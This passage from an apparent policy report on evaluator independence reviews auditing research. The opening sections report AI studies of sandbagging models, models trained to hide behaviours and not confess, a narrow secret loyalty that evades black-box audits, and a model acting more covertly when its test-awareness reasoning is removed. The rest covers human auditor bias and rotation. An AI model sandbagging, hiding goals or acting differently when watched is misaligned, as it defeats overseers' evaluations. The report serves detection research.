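In a later game, the auditors did badly despite white-box access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that sandbag, or perform below their true ability in tests. A team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours examining five models, two of which were sandbagging. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used detectors that looked for deception in the models' activations. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. The opposing team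 had given the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, which misled the human readers and set off the detectors.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This access would therefore help an evaluator a great deal in measuring what a model can do, but much less in determining whether it was sandbagging. The comparison between the phases is imperfect because the same people did both and had already spent 160 hours with the models when the second began.

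Human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs.

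Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped on only one of the four types of model, where the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the strongest training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse. The most successful tool was a black-box one that used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0%.

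With white-box tools, the agent sometimes found leads that it missed by chatting. In one version of the model, for example, it identified a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a tool that labels patterns in the activations. With two black-box tools, it identified the scepticism in 15 of 16.

Part of the problem was that the agent used its tools poorly. When one method required it to write the passages for the target model itself, the agent never used that method in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and its success rate did not improve. In other runs, a tool found a strong clue but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much access helps an unskilled evaluator than of how much it helps a specialist. It still counts against any rule that gives evaluators white-box access regardless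 of whether they know how to use it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, varied what auditors knew about a model instead of how much access they had to it. They trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions, then tried five black-box auditing techniques. The techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when the auditor also knew what would trigger it. Once the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the techniques had some success, but none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

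Training data was more revealing. An AI monitor that read samples of it could pick out the planted examples even when they were rare, though less precisely as they got rarer. But the planted examples encouraged users towards extreme and harmful acts, which probably made them easier to spot than subtler manipulation.

Black-box tests may also become less useful as models get better at telling when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who could not edit the reasoning would have seen only the lower rate. Anthropic used tools that read the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of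 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. Apollo Research is an outside evaluator and would benefit from the access it asks for, but its evidence is fairly direct because it concerns the sort of fault that a model's outputs can conceal.

### Testers who read the code

None of these experiments tested familiarity, because researchers cannot easily assign people at random to know a system well. In the closest experiments, software engineering researchers have compared people who read a program's code with people who see only what it does.

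Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1987, had 42 students and 32 professional programmers look for 34 known faults in four small programs. The professionals came from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

- In code reading, they had the specification and the source code, worked out what the code did, and compared the two.
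- In functional testing, a black-box method, they had the specification and could run the program.
- In structural testing, they used the source code to write tests that would run every statement, and saw the specification only afterwards.

Among the professionals, code reading found 1.24 more faults per program than the average of the other two methods (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), even though their experience was mainly in functional (black-box) testing. Functional testing found 1.11 more than structural testing. Code reading therefore found about 0.7 more faults per program than functional testing and 1.8 more than structural testing. Code reading and structural testing, the best and worst methods, both gave the tester the source code, so having the code mattered less than what the tester did with it. Among the students, code reading had no clear advantage over functional testing.

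Code reading did worse in later experiments. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, by Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, reports eight replications, six of which included code reading, with 455 students in Spain and Uruguay. Black-box testing and a stricter form of structural testing did equally well, and both beat code reading, whose results varied a lot from program to program. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because a tester got credit for writing a test that would expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the failure, while a code reader had to report the fault itself.

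*Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques* (Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo, 2017) combined four new experiments with seven earlier ones and found no significant difference in efficiency between the techniques, but the choice of program had a significant effect.

Differences in skill could explain why these results differ from the original ones. Basili and Selby's professionals had an average of ten years' experience, and reading code may help only people who are good at it, just as white-box tools did little for an AI agent that used them badly. Program size also matters. The programs in the replications had 146 to 209 lines, so a black-box tester could try much of what they did. Testers can't cover that much of a frontier model's behavior, but they also can't read the model the way a programmer reads 200 lines of code.

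Basili and Selby also found that code readers caught more interface faults, where one part of a program makes wrong assumptions about another, while functional testers caught more control faults, where the program takes the wrong path. This gives some support for putting both kinds of evaluator on a team, since their findings would overlap less.

The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. Code readers gave the most accurate estimates and functional testers the least accurate. For an AI evaluator, the accuracy of this estimate could matter as much as the number of faults found, since a report that finds nothing is of little use unless its author can judge how much they might have missed. However, people can misjudge their own methods. Vegas, Riofrío and Marcos (2020), in *On (Mis)perceptions of testing effectiveness*, suggest that testers' opinions of a technique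 may depend on how well they think they applied it.

Even Basili and Selby's code readers were new to the programs they examined, and the code had no comments. To isolate the effect of familiarity, an experiment would have to compare someone who had worked on a system for years with an equally skilled stranger who had the same files, and none of these experiments did. The participants also had good reason to report what they found, because Basili and Selby graded the students on their work and the professionals hoped the results would improve testing at their workplace.

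## Experiments on how incentives bend an evaluator's judgement

The students and programmers who hunted for planted faults lost nothing by finding one, but real evaluators often do, because a serious fault can delay a launch, annoy a client or embarrass a friend. Psychologists and economists have measured the effect of such pressure on accountants, forensic psychologists, students and pollution auditors by giving them the same evidence and varying who they worked for or how they were paid. None of them evaluated AI systems, so applying the results to AI evaluation is an inference, and it is safer for some results than for others.

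### How people reason towards the conclusion they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias arises because they search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may remember more of their successes than their failures.

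People can also stop reasoning when it suits them. Kunda discusses a theory by Kruglanski and colleagues in which people with different wishes follow much the same line of thought but stop, or "freeze", at different points.

AI testing leaves a lot of room for this. Suppose a model gets a low score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. An evaluator who hopes the model is safe may write down the score and move on, while one who expects danger may spend another week on elicitation. If the score is high, the hopeful evaluator may spend the extra week looking for a bug in the scoring. Neither has falsified anything, and both could defend every step.

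Wanting to be accurate reduces some errors. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Evaluators should therefore know before testing starts that their judgements will be reviewed. However, the participants had no reason to prefer one answer, so the experiments don't show whether wanting to be accurate can overcome wanting a particular result.

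### Valuing a company for a client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, and then each wrote an appraisal that only the experimenter would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if their appraisal came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. They had nothing to gain by favouring their clients in this appraisal.

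Agents who valued a company favoured the side they represented. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of $7.8 million. When asked how far their role had moved their figures, the two groups admitted to shifts that add up to only about $1 million. In a second, similar experiment, 57% of agents bet that their appraisal was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

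The way agents were paid had no significant effect on their private appraisals. Agents on a flat $9 fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from a good deal for their client. If AI evaluators are similar, a flat fee like the one OpenAI offers removes a reason to lie but not the bias that comes from working for someone. This evidence is weak, though, because 56 agents divided among six conditions are too few to rule out an effect of pay.

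Pay did seem to affect what agents told their clients. About 56% of agents who hoped the client would reward them with future business urged a more extreme valuation (a higher price for a seller or a lower one for a buyer), compared with about 28% of those on a flat fee.

The second experiment also varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about home towns and hobbies. These differences had no significant effect. Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's side by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the gap could be chance (p = 0.11). A few minutes of small talk is also a weak test of familiarity, since an embedded evaluator spends months with a company's staff.

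Most of these agents were young people who had answered advertisements, and they may have lacked the habits that professionals learn, so Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. They gave the auditors five problems to which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that they were the company's external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors' years of experience made no difference.

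Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but it came from one line in a questionnaire, with no real client and no money at stake. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had just collapsed in disgrace. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. Perhaps the investor's auditors were too harsh, as an evaluator who works for a company's critics might be.

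### Whether expertise protects

The clearest test of experts comes from the courts, where each side hires its own. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to sides. In ordinary cases, a prosecutor's expert may think an offender more dangerous than the defence's expert does simply because the lawyers picked experts who already held convenient views. Assigning the experts ruled out that explanation.

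Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers deceived the experts. They offered free training in two standard tools for assessing offenders to experts who would then score some case files for $100 per file. Three weeks later, a lawyer talked to the experts for 15 minutes about a large case. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Everyone scored the same three main files. The case was invented, but only four people guessed this.

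The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on the Psychopathy Checklist, on average, than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then compared each prosecution expert with each defence expert. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairs.

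The size of the gap was unrelated to the experts' experience or specialty. When the researchers later showed the participants their scores, older experts thought the younger ones were most vulnerable to bias, while newcomers thought it was the experienced ones. Pacific Standard quotes Murrie as saying that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". An evaluator's sincere assurance that a client has no influence on them is therefore very weak evidence of independence.

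Careful thought may not help either. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the researcher Dan Kahan explains that what people want to believe can bias slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. An evaluator with more technical skill might be better at finding plausible reasons to doubt an unwelcome result.

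According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the forensic experts' bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools. By analogy, working for a company should distort an automated score less than an evaluator's judgement, based on reading transcripts, of whether a model was trying to deceive.

Even when a score is objective, evaluators can choose how to present it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a later survey that asked 109 evaluators how they report results from a version of the more objective tool. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting methods that made the risk look as low as possible. The survey doesn't show that defence work caused this preference, because lawyers may have chosen evaluators who already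 reported that way. A company that chooses its own AI evaluators could benefit from both effects, by picking sympathetic people who then become more sympathetic.

### Disclosing a conflict

Evaluators often disclose their conflicts of interest, as METR does with its staff's friendships in AI companies. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. They had 147 students estimate the value of the coins in six jars, some as advisers and others as guessers. An adviser examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to a guesser, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. All guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while the other advisers earned more when it was too high. In one group, guessers saw a notice in large bold type saying that the adviser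 earned more from high guesses.

Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation with the same title, gives the averages:

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
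| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The guessers moved further away from the advice, but only by about $2.50, and they made larger errors and earned less money. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the distrust they expect, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

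Unlike the reader in Crawford and Sobel's model, the guessers knew only that a bias existed, not how large it was. Readers of an AI company's risk report are in the same position.

The coin-jar experiment was flawed because most people underestimated what was in the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. Cain describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses from much better information. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested an average of $236,000 when their incentive was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000. A later direct replication again found that advice was more biased with disclosure, but that disclosure had little or no effect on the people who received the advice. The evidence that disclosure encourages exaggeration is therefore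 stronger than the evidence that it leaves recipients worse off.

Disclosure can also improve advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to put themselves first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make lies unrealistically easy to identify. In some of these experiments, people learned the true value after each round, or could punish bad advisers automatically. When honest experts could disagree, a biased adviser can plausibly deny bad intent.

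Cain has earlier results to defend, and the criticism partly applies to them too. With disclosure, the coin-jar advisers suggested about $7 more than they privately believed, so most of their bias was deliberate. Still, deniability matters for AI evaluation. If an evaluator reports that a safeguard failed 3 of 100 published tests, another team can expose a lie. Bad faith is much harder to prove when the evaluator only calls the safeguard "adequate", and disclosing a conflict may then do less good.

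A person who hears an adviser disclose a conflict of interest face to face may feel pressure to follow the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, report six experiments in which disclosure could lower recipients' trust in advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, because recipients felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. This pressure seems more likely to affect an embedded evaluator who works beside the company's staff than a regulator who reads the evaluator's report in another city.

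These experiments leave out one benefit of disclosure. The coin-jar guessers couldn't choose another adviser, but a regulator who learns that an evaluator owns shares in a company can ask for a different evaluator.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the incentives of working auditors and checked their reports against independent measurements. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and air.

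This system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while the proper measurements would have cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors were evidently making up numbers. The three-year limit resembles Tirole's advice to keep relationships short, but it didn't prevent false reports, probably because an auditor with a reputation for leniency could always find another plant.

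The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 of them, chosen at random, in the old system and moved the other 233 to a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
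- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system without telling the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors in the old system had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

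The pattern for all pollutants together was similar. The last row of this table is a calculation from the first two:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Violations in auditors' reports for every 100 in the back-checks | 35 | 86 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In DeAngelo's terms, it mostly raised the probability that an auditor reports a breach. It must also have raised the probability that an auditor finds one, because an auditor who never takes a measurement has found no breach to hide.

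Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than in the old one, so the reform didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Accurate reports probably made plants clean up where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a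 few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

Duflo and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the new system was responsible, because every plant in it got all the parts together. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and the parts probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the larger fee and invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, even with back-checks. Randomly assigning auditors wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

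The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised a check could happen anywhere. But the researchers didn't randomise either of these, so the experiment doesn't prove that pooled pay or assigned auditors would work alone.

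Gujarat's auditors were mostly fabricating data, while the agents in the company-valuation experiments seem to have fooled themselves. Those agents stayed biased despite a flat fee and a small reward for accuracy. Back-checks might also help with sincere bias, because they show people how wrong they were. Before the bonus started, the researchers showed each Gujarat auditor how their first-year readings would have scored. The agents had no such feedback before their appraisals, so these experiments don't show whether feedback would have helped them.

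Back-checks also require something that two teams can both measure. Outsiders can repeat a test of how often a safeguard fails, but not a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Gujarat had engineering colleges that knew how to take the readings and would never audit these plants themselves, whereas few qualified AI evaluators are that detached from AI companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where auditors must first learn a client's books. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, because learning about a frontier model takes longer than a day's visit to a factory. The reform also did nothing about the roughly 30% of plants that filed no audit in a typical year.

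Even so, a company could adapt back-checks without replacing the people who know its systems best. If outsiders repeated a random fifth of an internal team's tests, and the team had falsified ten results, the chance that the outsiders would repeat none of those ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Repeating tests would not catch an evaluator who hopes for a low score, records one and stops too early, because the score is genuine and the repeat would confirm it. To catch that, the outsiders would have to continue the elicitation themselves or choose some of the tests.

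## Records of accountants, bank examiners and aircraft certifiers

How long an embedded evaluator should stay depends on whether they learn a company's business faster than they become lenient towards it. Laboratory experiments cannot settle this when participants get to know each other through only a few minutes of small talk. Accountants, factory inspectors, bank examiners and aircraft engineers have checked real organisations for decades, where the stakes were real, and researchers can look up who did the checking and what went wrong later. But these evaluators were rarely assigned at random, so much of the difficulty is working out what else differed between those who already knew an organisation and those who didn't.

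### Auditors in their first years with a client

An auditor who seriously doubts that a client will survive the coming year has to put a "going-concern" warning in the audit report. Clients hate these warnings, so whether an auditor gives one is a rough test of their nerve as well as their knowledge. Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu's *Inquiry into Auditor Independence* (2002), a submission to the Australian parliament, reprints a study by Geiger and Raghunandan of 117 US companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998 after visible financial trouble. Only 59 of them had received a warning in their last audit report.

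Auditors in their early years with a client were less likely to have given the warning (p = 0.03), after adjustment for the company's size, its financial distress, any debt default, and the time between the report and the bankruptcy. The difference faded after about five years.

Geiger and Raghunandan offer two explanations and cannot choose between them. One follows DeAngelo's account of underbidding: an auditor has most to fear from dismissal in the early years, before the fees have covered the initial loss. The other is that a new auditor doesn't yet understand the business and is too ready to believe management's rescue plan. In DeAngelo's terms, underbidding makes the auditor less likely to report a problem, while ignorance makes them less likely to find it. A client could remove the fear of dismissal by paying a full fee from the first year under a contract it can't cancel, but the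 auditor can learn the business only by spending time with the client.

Other measures gave a similar pattern. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. Financial reports were of lower quality when the auditor had served two or three years than when it had served four to eight, and they were no worse at nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared companies cited for fraud between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a client, with no sign that it became more likely again in long relationships.

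Taken at face value, these results suggest that auditors learn quickly and don't become lenient at all. Audit firms liked the results because they support the case against any law that would make companies change auditors regularly. When a parliamentary committee asked about research showing auditors to be "quite ineffective" in their first two years, Deloitte sent it the bankruptcy study, even though the finding reflects poorly on audit firms.

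Later evidence weakens the bankruptcy result. Read and Yezegel (2016), in *Auditor Tenure and Going Concern Opinions for Bankrupt Clients*, repeated the test on 401 bankruptcies from 2002 to 2008. Among the four largest audit firms, they found no significant link between missed warnings and how long the firm had audited the client.

### Why new auditors look worse than they are

Companies with bad accounts change auditors more often. They quarrel with the auditor and look for a more lenient one, or the auditor decides the client is too risky and resigns. Newly appointed auditors therefore get a disproportionate share of clients with bad accounts.

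This alone can produce the whole pattern. Imagine 50 well-run companies that keep each auditor for ten years and 50 troubled ones that change every two years. In any given year, a well-run company has a 2% chance of a serious misstatement and a troubled one has a 10% chance, whoever audits it. If the changes are spread evenly, auditors in their first two years with a client have all 50 troubled companies and 10 of the well-run ones, and 8.7% of these companies have a serious misstatement each year. Auditors in their third year or later have only well-run companies, so their rate is 2%. The new auditors look more than four times worse, although an auditor's time with a client has no effect on misstatements in this example.

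Real figures have the same ambiguity. *Changing Auditors?* (2025) cites statistics from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), on the most serious kind of restatement, in which a company has to reissue its accounts. About 3% of companies a year did this between 2005 and 2024. Just under 30% of these restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while 11% of all companies changed auditors in an average year. These figures imply a restatement rate of about 8% after a change and 2.4% otherwise. Perhaps the new auditors were catching their predecessors' mistakes, or perhaps companies in trouble had fired the predecessors, and these two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the new auditors.

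Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, dealt with the problem by following each pair of company and auditor over time. They found that long relationships differed from short ones from the start, in ways related to audit quality. They found no evidence that quality changed over time within a single relationship. The effects of learning and growing familiarity might both be weak, or they might cancel out, and this method can't distinguish between these possibilities. But the findings do undercut the claim that the early studies measured a learning curve.

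Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, avoided part of the problem in a different way, and their results favour newcomers. They took 3,465 misstatements that began between 2000 and 2013 and compared how long the auditor had served when each one began with how many annual reports it affected. The length of a misstatement can't affect how long the auditor had served before it began. Compared with misstatements under auditors who had served four to ten years, those under auditors with three years or fewer were about 9% shorter, and those under auditors with eleven or more were about 6% longer. Nearly all of the slowdown in discovery came in the first ten years.

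This still compares different companies, and the long-serving auditors had larger and more complicated clients. Singer and Zhang adjusted for that as far as their data allowed. The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 gave them a better test, because it forced all of its clients to find a new auditor whether their accounts were good or bad. Singer and Zhang found 87 former Andersen clients with misstatements that had begun in 2000 or 2001, and matched them with 868 misstating companies that kept their auditors. The misstatements affected an average of 2.98 annual reports at the former Andersen clients and 3.43 at the others.

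The gap was smaller at companies that had probably followed their old Andersen team to its new firm, as expected if the gap came from having new people do the audit. Another possible explanation is that anyone who took over an Andersen client in 2002 would have checked it with unusual care. Singer and Zhang tested this by looking at clients of the Andersen offices involved in the worst scandals, and found that the gap was not significantly larger there. But the test is weak, because only about 16% of the 87 companies had used those offices. The data also include only errors that someone eventually found, and don't record whether the auditor found them.

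### What happens when the law forces a change

Laws that make every company change its auditor on a schedule should remove most of the selection problem. Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, normally after ten years, though some countries allow extensions. The partner in charge must change after seven years. The United States requires only a change of partner, every five years. In 2011 the PCAOB suggested rotating whole firms, but most of the 684 letters it received were against the idea, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid it.

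Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, collected 128 studies and classed 43 as favourable to mandatory rotation, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. The even split is less informative than it looks because 52 of the 80 studies about changing the audit firm came from countries that had never required it. Many of those 52 used ordinary differences in length of service as a stand-in for forced rotation, which reintroduces the selection problem.

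Italy has the longest record, having required companies to change audit firms since 1975. Singer and Zhang describe two studies from the period when an Italian auditor could serve at most three terms of three years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found more signs of manipulated accounts in the first three years after a forced change than later, which is decent evidence that new auditors have something to learn. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found that auditors became more cautious in their final term. A likely reason is that they knew a successor would soon read their files. If so, some of the benefit of rotation comes before the auditor leaves.

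Changing the whole organisation also has a different effect from changing the person. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, studied the "key audit matters" in European audit reports, which are the issues that most needed the auditors' attention. Across 6,103 company-years in 29 countries, a new audit firm changed these lists considerably, while a new partner from the same firm hardly changed them. The effect lasted only for the year of the change. A different list isn't necessarily a better one, though, and Federsel cites a study of Italy by Horton and colleagues in which only changes of partner improved audit quality.

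American evidence mostly suggests that an audit partner's tenure has little effect on audit quality. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used PCAOB data for 2008 to 2014 and found no decline in quality over a partner's term and little benefit from a new partner. They also found that firms had the incoming partner "shadow" the outgoing one before the handover. Shadowing preserves knowledge but probably also passes on habits and friendships. Researchers quoted by CFO Dive found some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely just after a forced change of partner.

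The European reform is hard to judge. According to EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?*, Mnif and Bouassida (2026) found less manipulation of earnings after the reform. They also found less manipulation where auditors had served longer, which is the opposite of what the rotation rule assumes. The reform introduced several other measures at the same time, including limits on selling consultancy to audit clients, so the effect of rotation is hard to isolate, as the effect of any single change was in the Gujarat experiment.

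None of this is a good argument for replacing evaluators every year or two. The forced changes in Italy suggest that a new auditor takes about three years to become fully useful, and there is little evidence that long service does harm. But the Andersen result suggests that a review by an unfamiliar firm speeds up the discovery of errors the first firm missed. A company or regulator could get this benefit and keep the incumbent by having a different organisation review the incumbent's files from time to time.

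### Factory inspectors who come back

Big clothing and electronics brands send inspectors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime, blocked fire exits and other breaches of a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, asked which inspectors record the most violations. As Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) summarise the results, they analysed nearly 17,000 inspections at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Teams recorded fewer violations in four situations:

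- Someone on the team had inspected that supplier before.
- The team had less experience or training.
- Every member was male.
- The supplier paid for the inspection, not the brand.

Better-trained inspectors found more problems, while inspectors more familiar with a particular factory recorded fewer. These two effects are hard to separate in accounting studies, because auditors also gain general experience during their years with a client. For AI evaluation, this suggests favoring people who have examined many companies' systems over people who have spent a long time at one company.

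A returning inspector might also record fewer violations because the factory had fixed the ones they found last time. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Hugill, 2014) interprets the pattern as laxity, and the effect of who pays supports this interpretation, since a supplier's paying for an inspection doesn't fix any violations. But nobody went back to measure the true number of violations, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution, so we don't know how many the inspectors missed.

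### Examiners who alternate, and examiners who stay

Bank supervision allows a cleaner comparison between two kinds of evaluator. Many American banks have a state charter, and state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them on a fixed schedule. Each examination ends in a confidential rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). Since neither the bank nor the examiner chooses whose turn it is, differences between the two sets of ratings reflect differences between the examiners.

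Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this schedule to compare federal and state ratings of the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed the downgrades when their turn came. Banks also reported more bad loans while under federal examination.

Banks failed more often where the gap between state and federal ratings was wider, and they were slower to repay government rescue money. This suggests that state examiners were not lenient because they knew the local economy better and could tell which worrying loans would be repaid. If they had been, lenient states should have had no more bank failures than strict ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners gave more weight to local economic conditions, perhaps because they were reluctant to restrict lending in a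 weak local economy, and that a shortage of staff and money explained some of the gap. They found no support for the popular theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks. The bias came from the institution's priorities, which a rule on shareholdings or future employment would not change.

At the largest banks, resident examiners work on the premises for years. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), which a government commission later made public, blamed the New York Fed's culture more than any lack of access or intelligence among examiners. Staff deferred to the banks and to their own superiors, and they worked so hard to reach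 consensus that they weakened their findings. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and protecting them when they did.

In 2011 the New York Fed hired a group of specialist examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it placed at Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, the senior Fed official at Goldman pressed her to change this finding, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months, because she refused. She had secretly recorded around 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in which her superiors urge her to soften her view.

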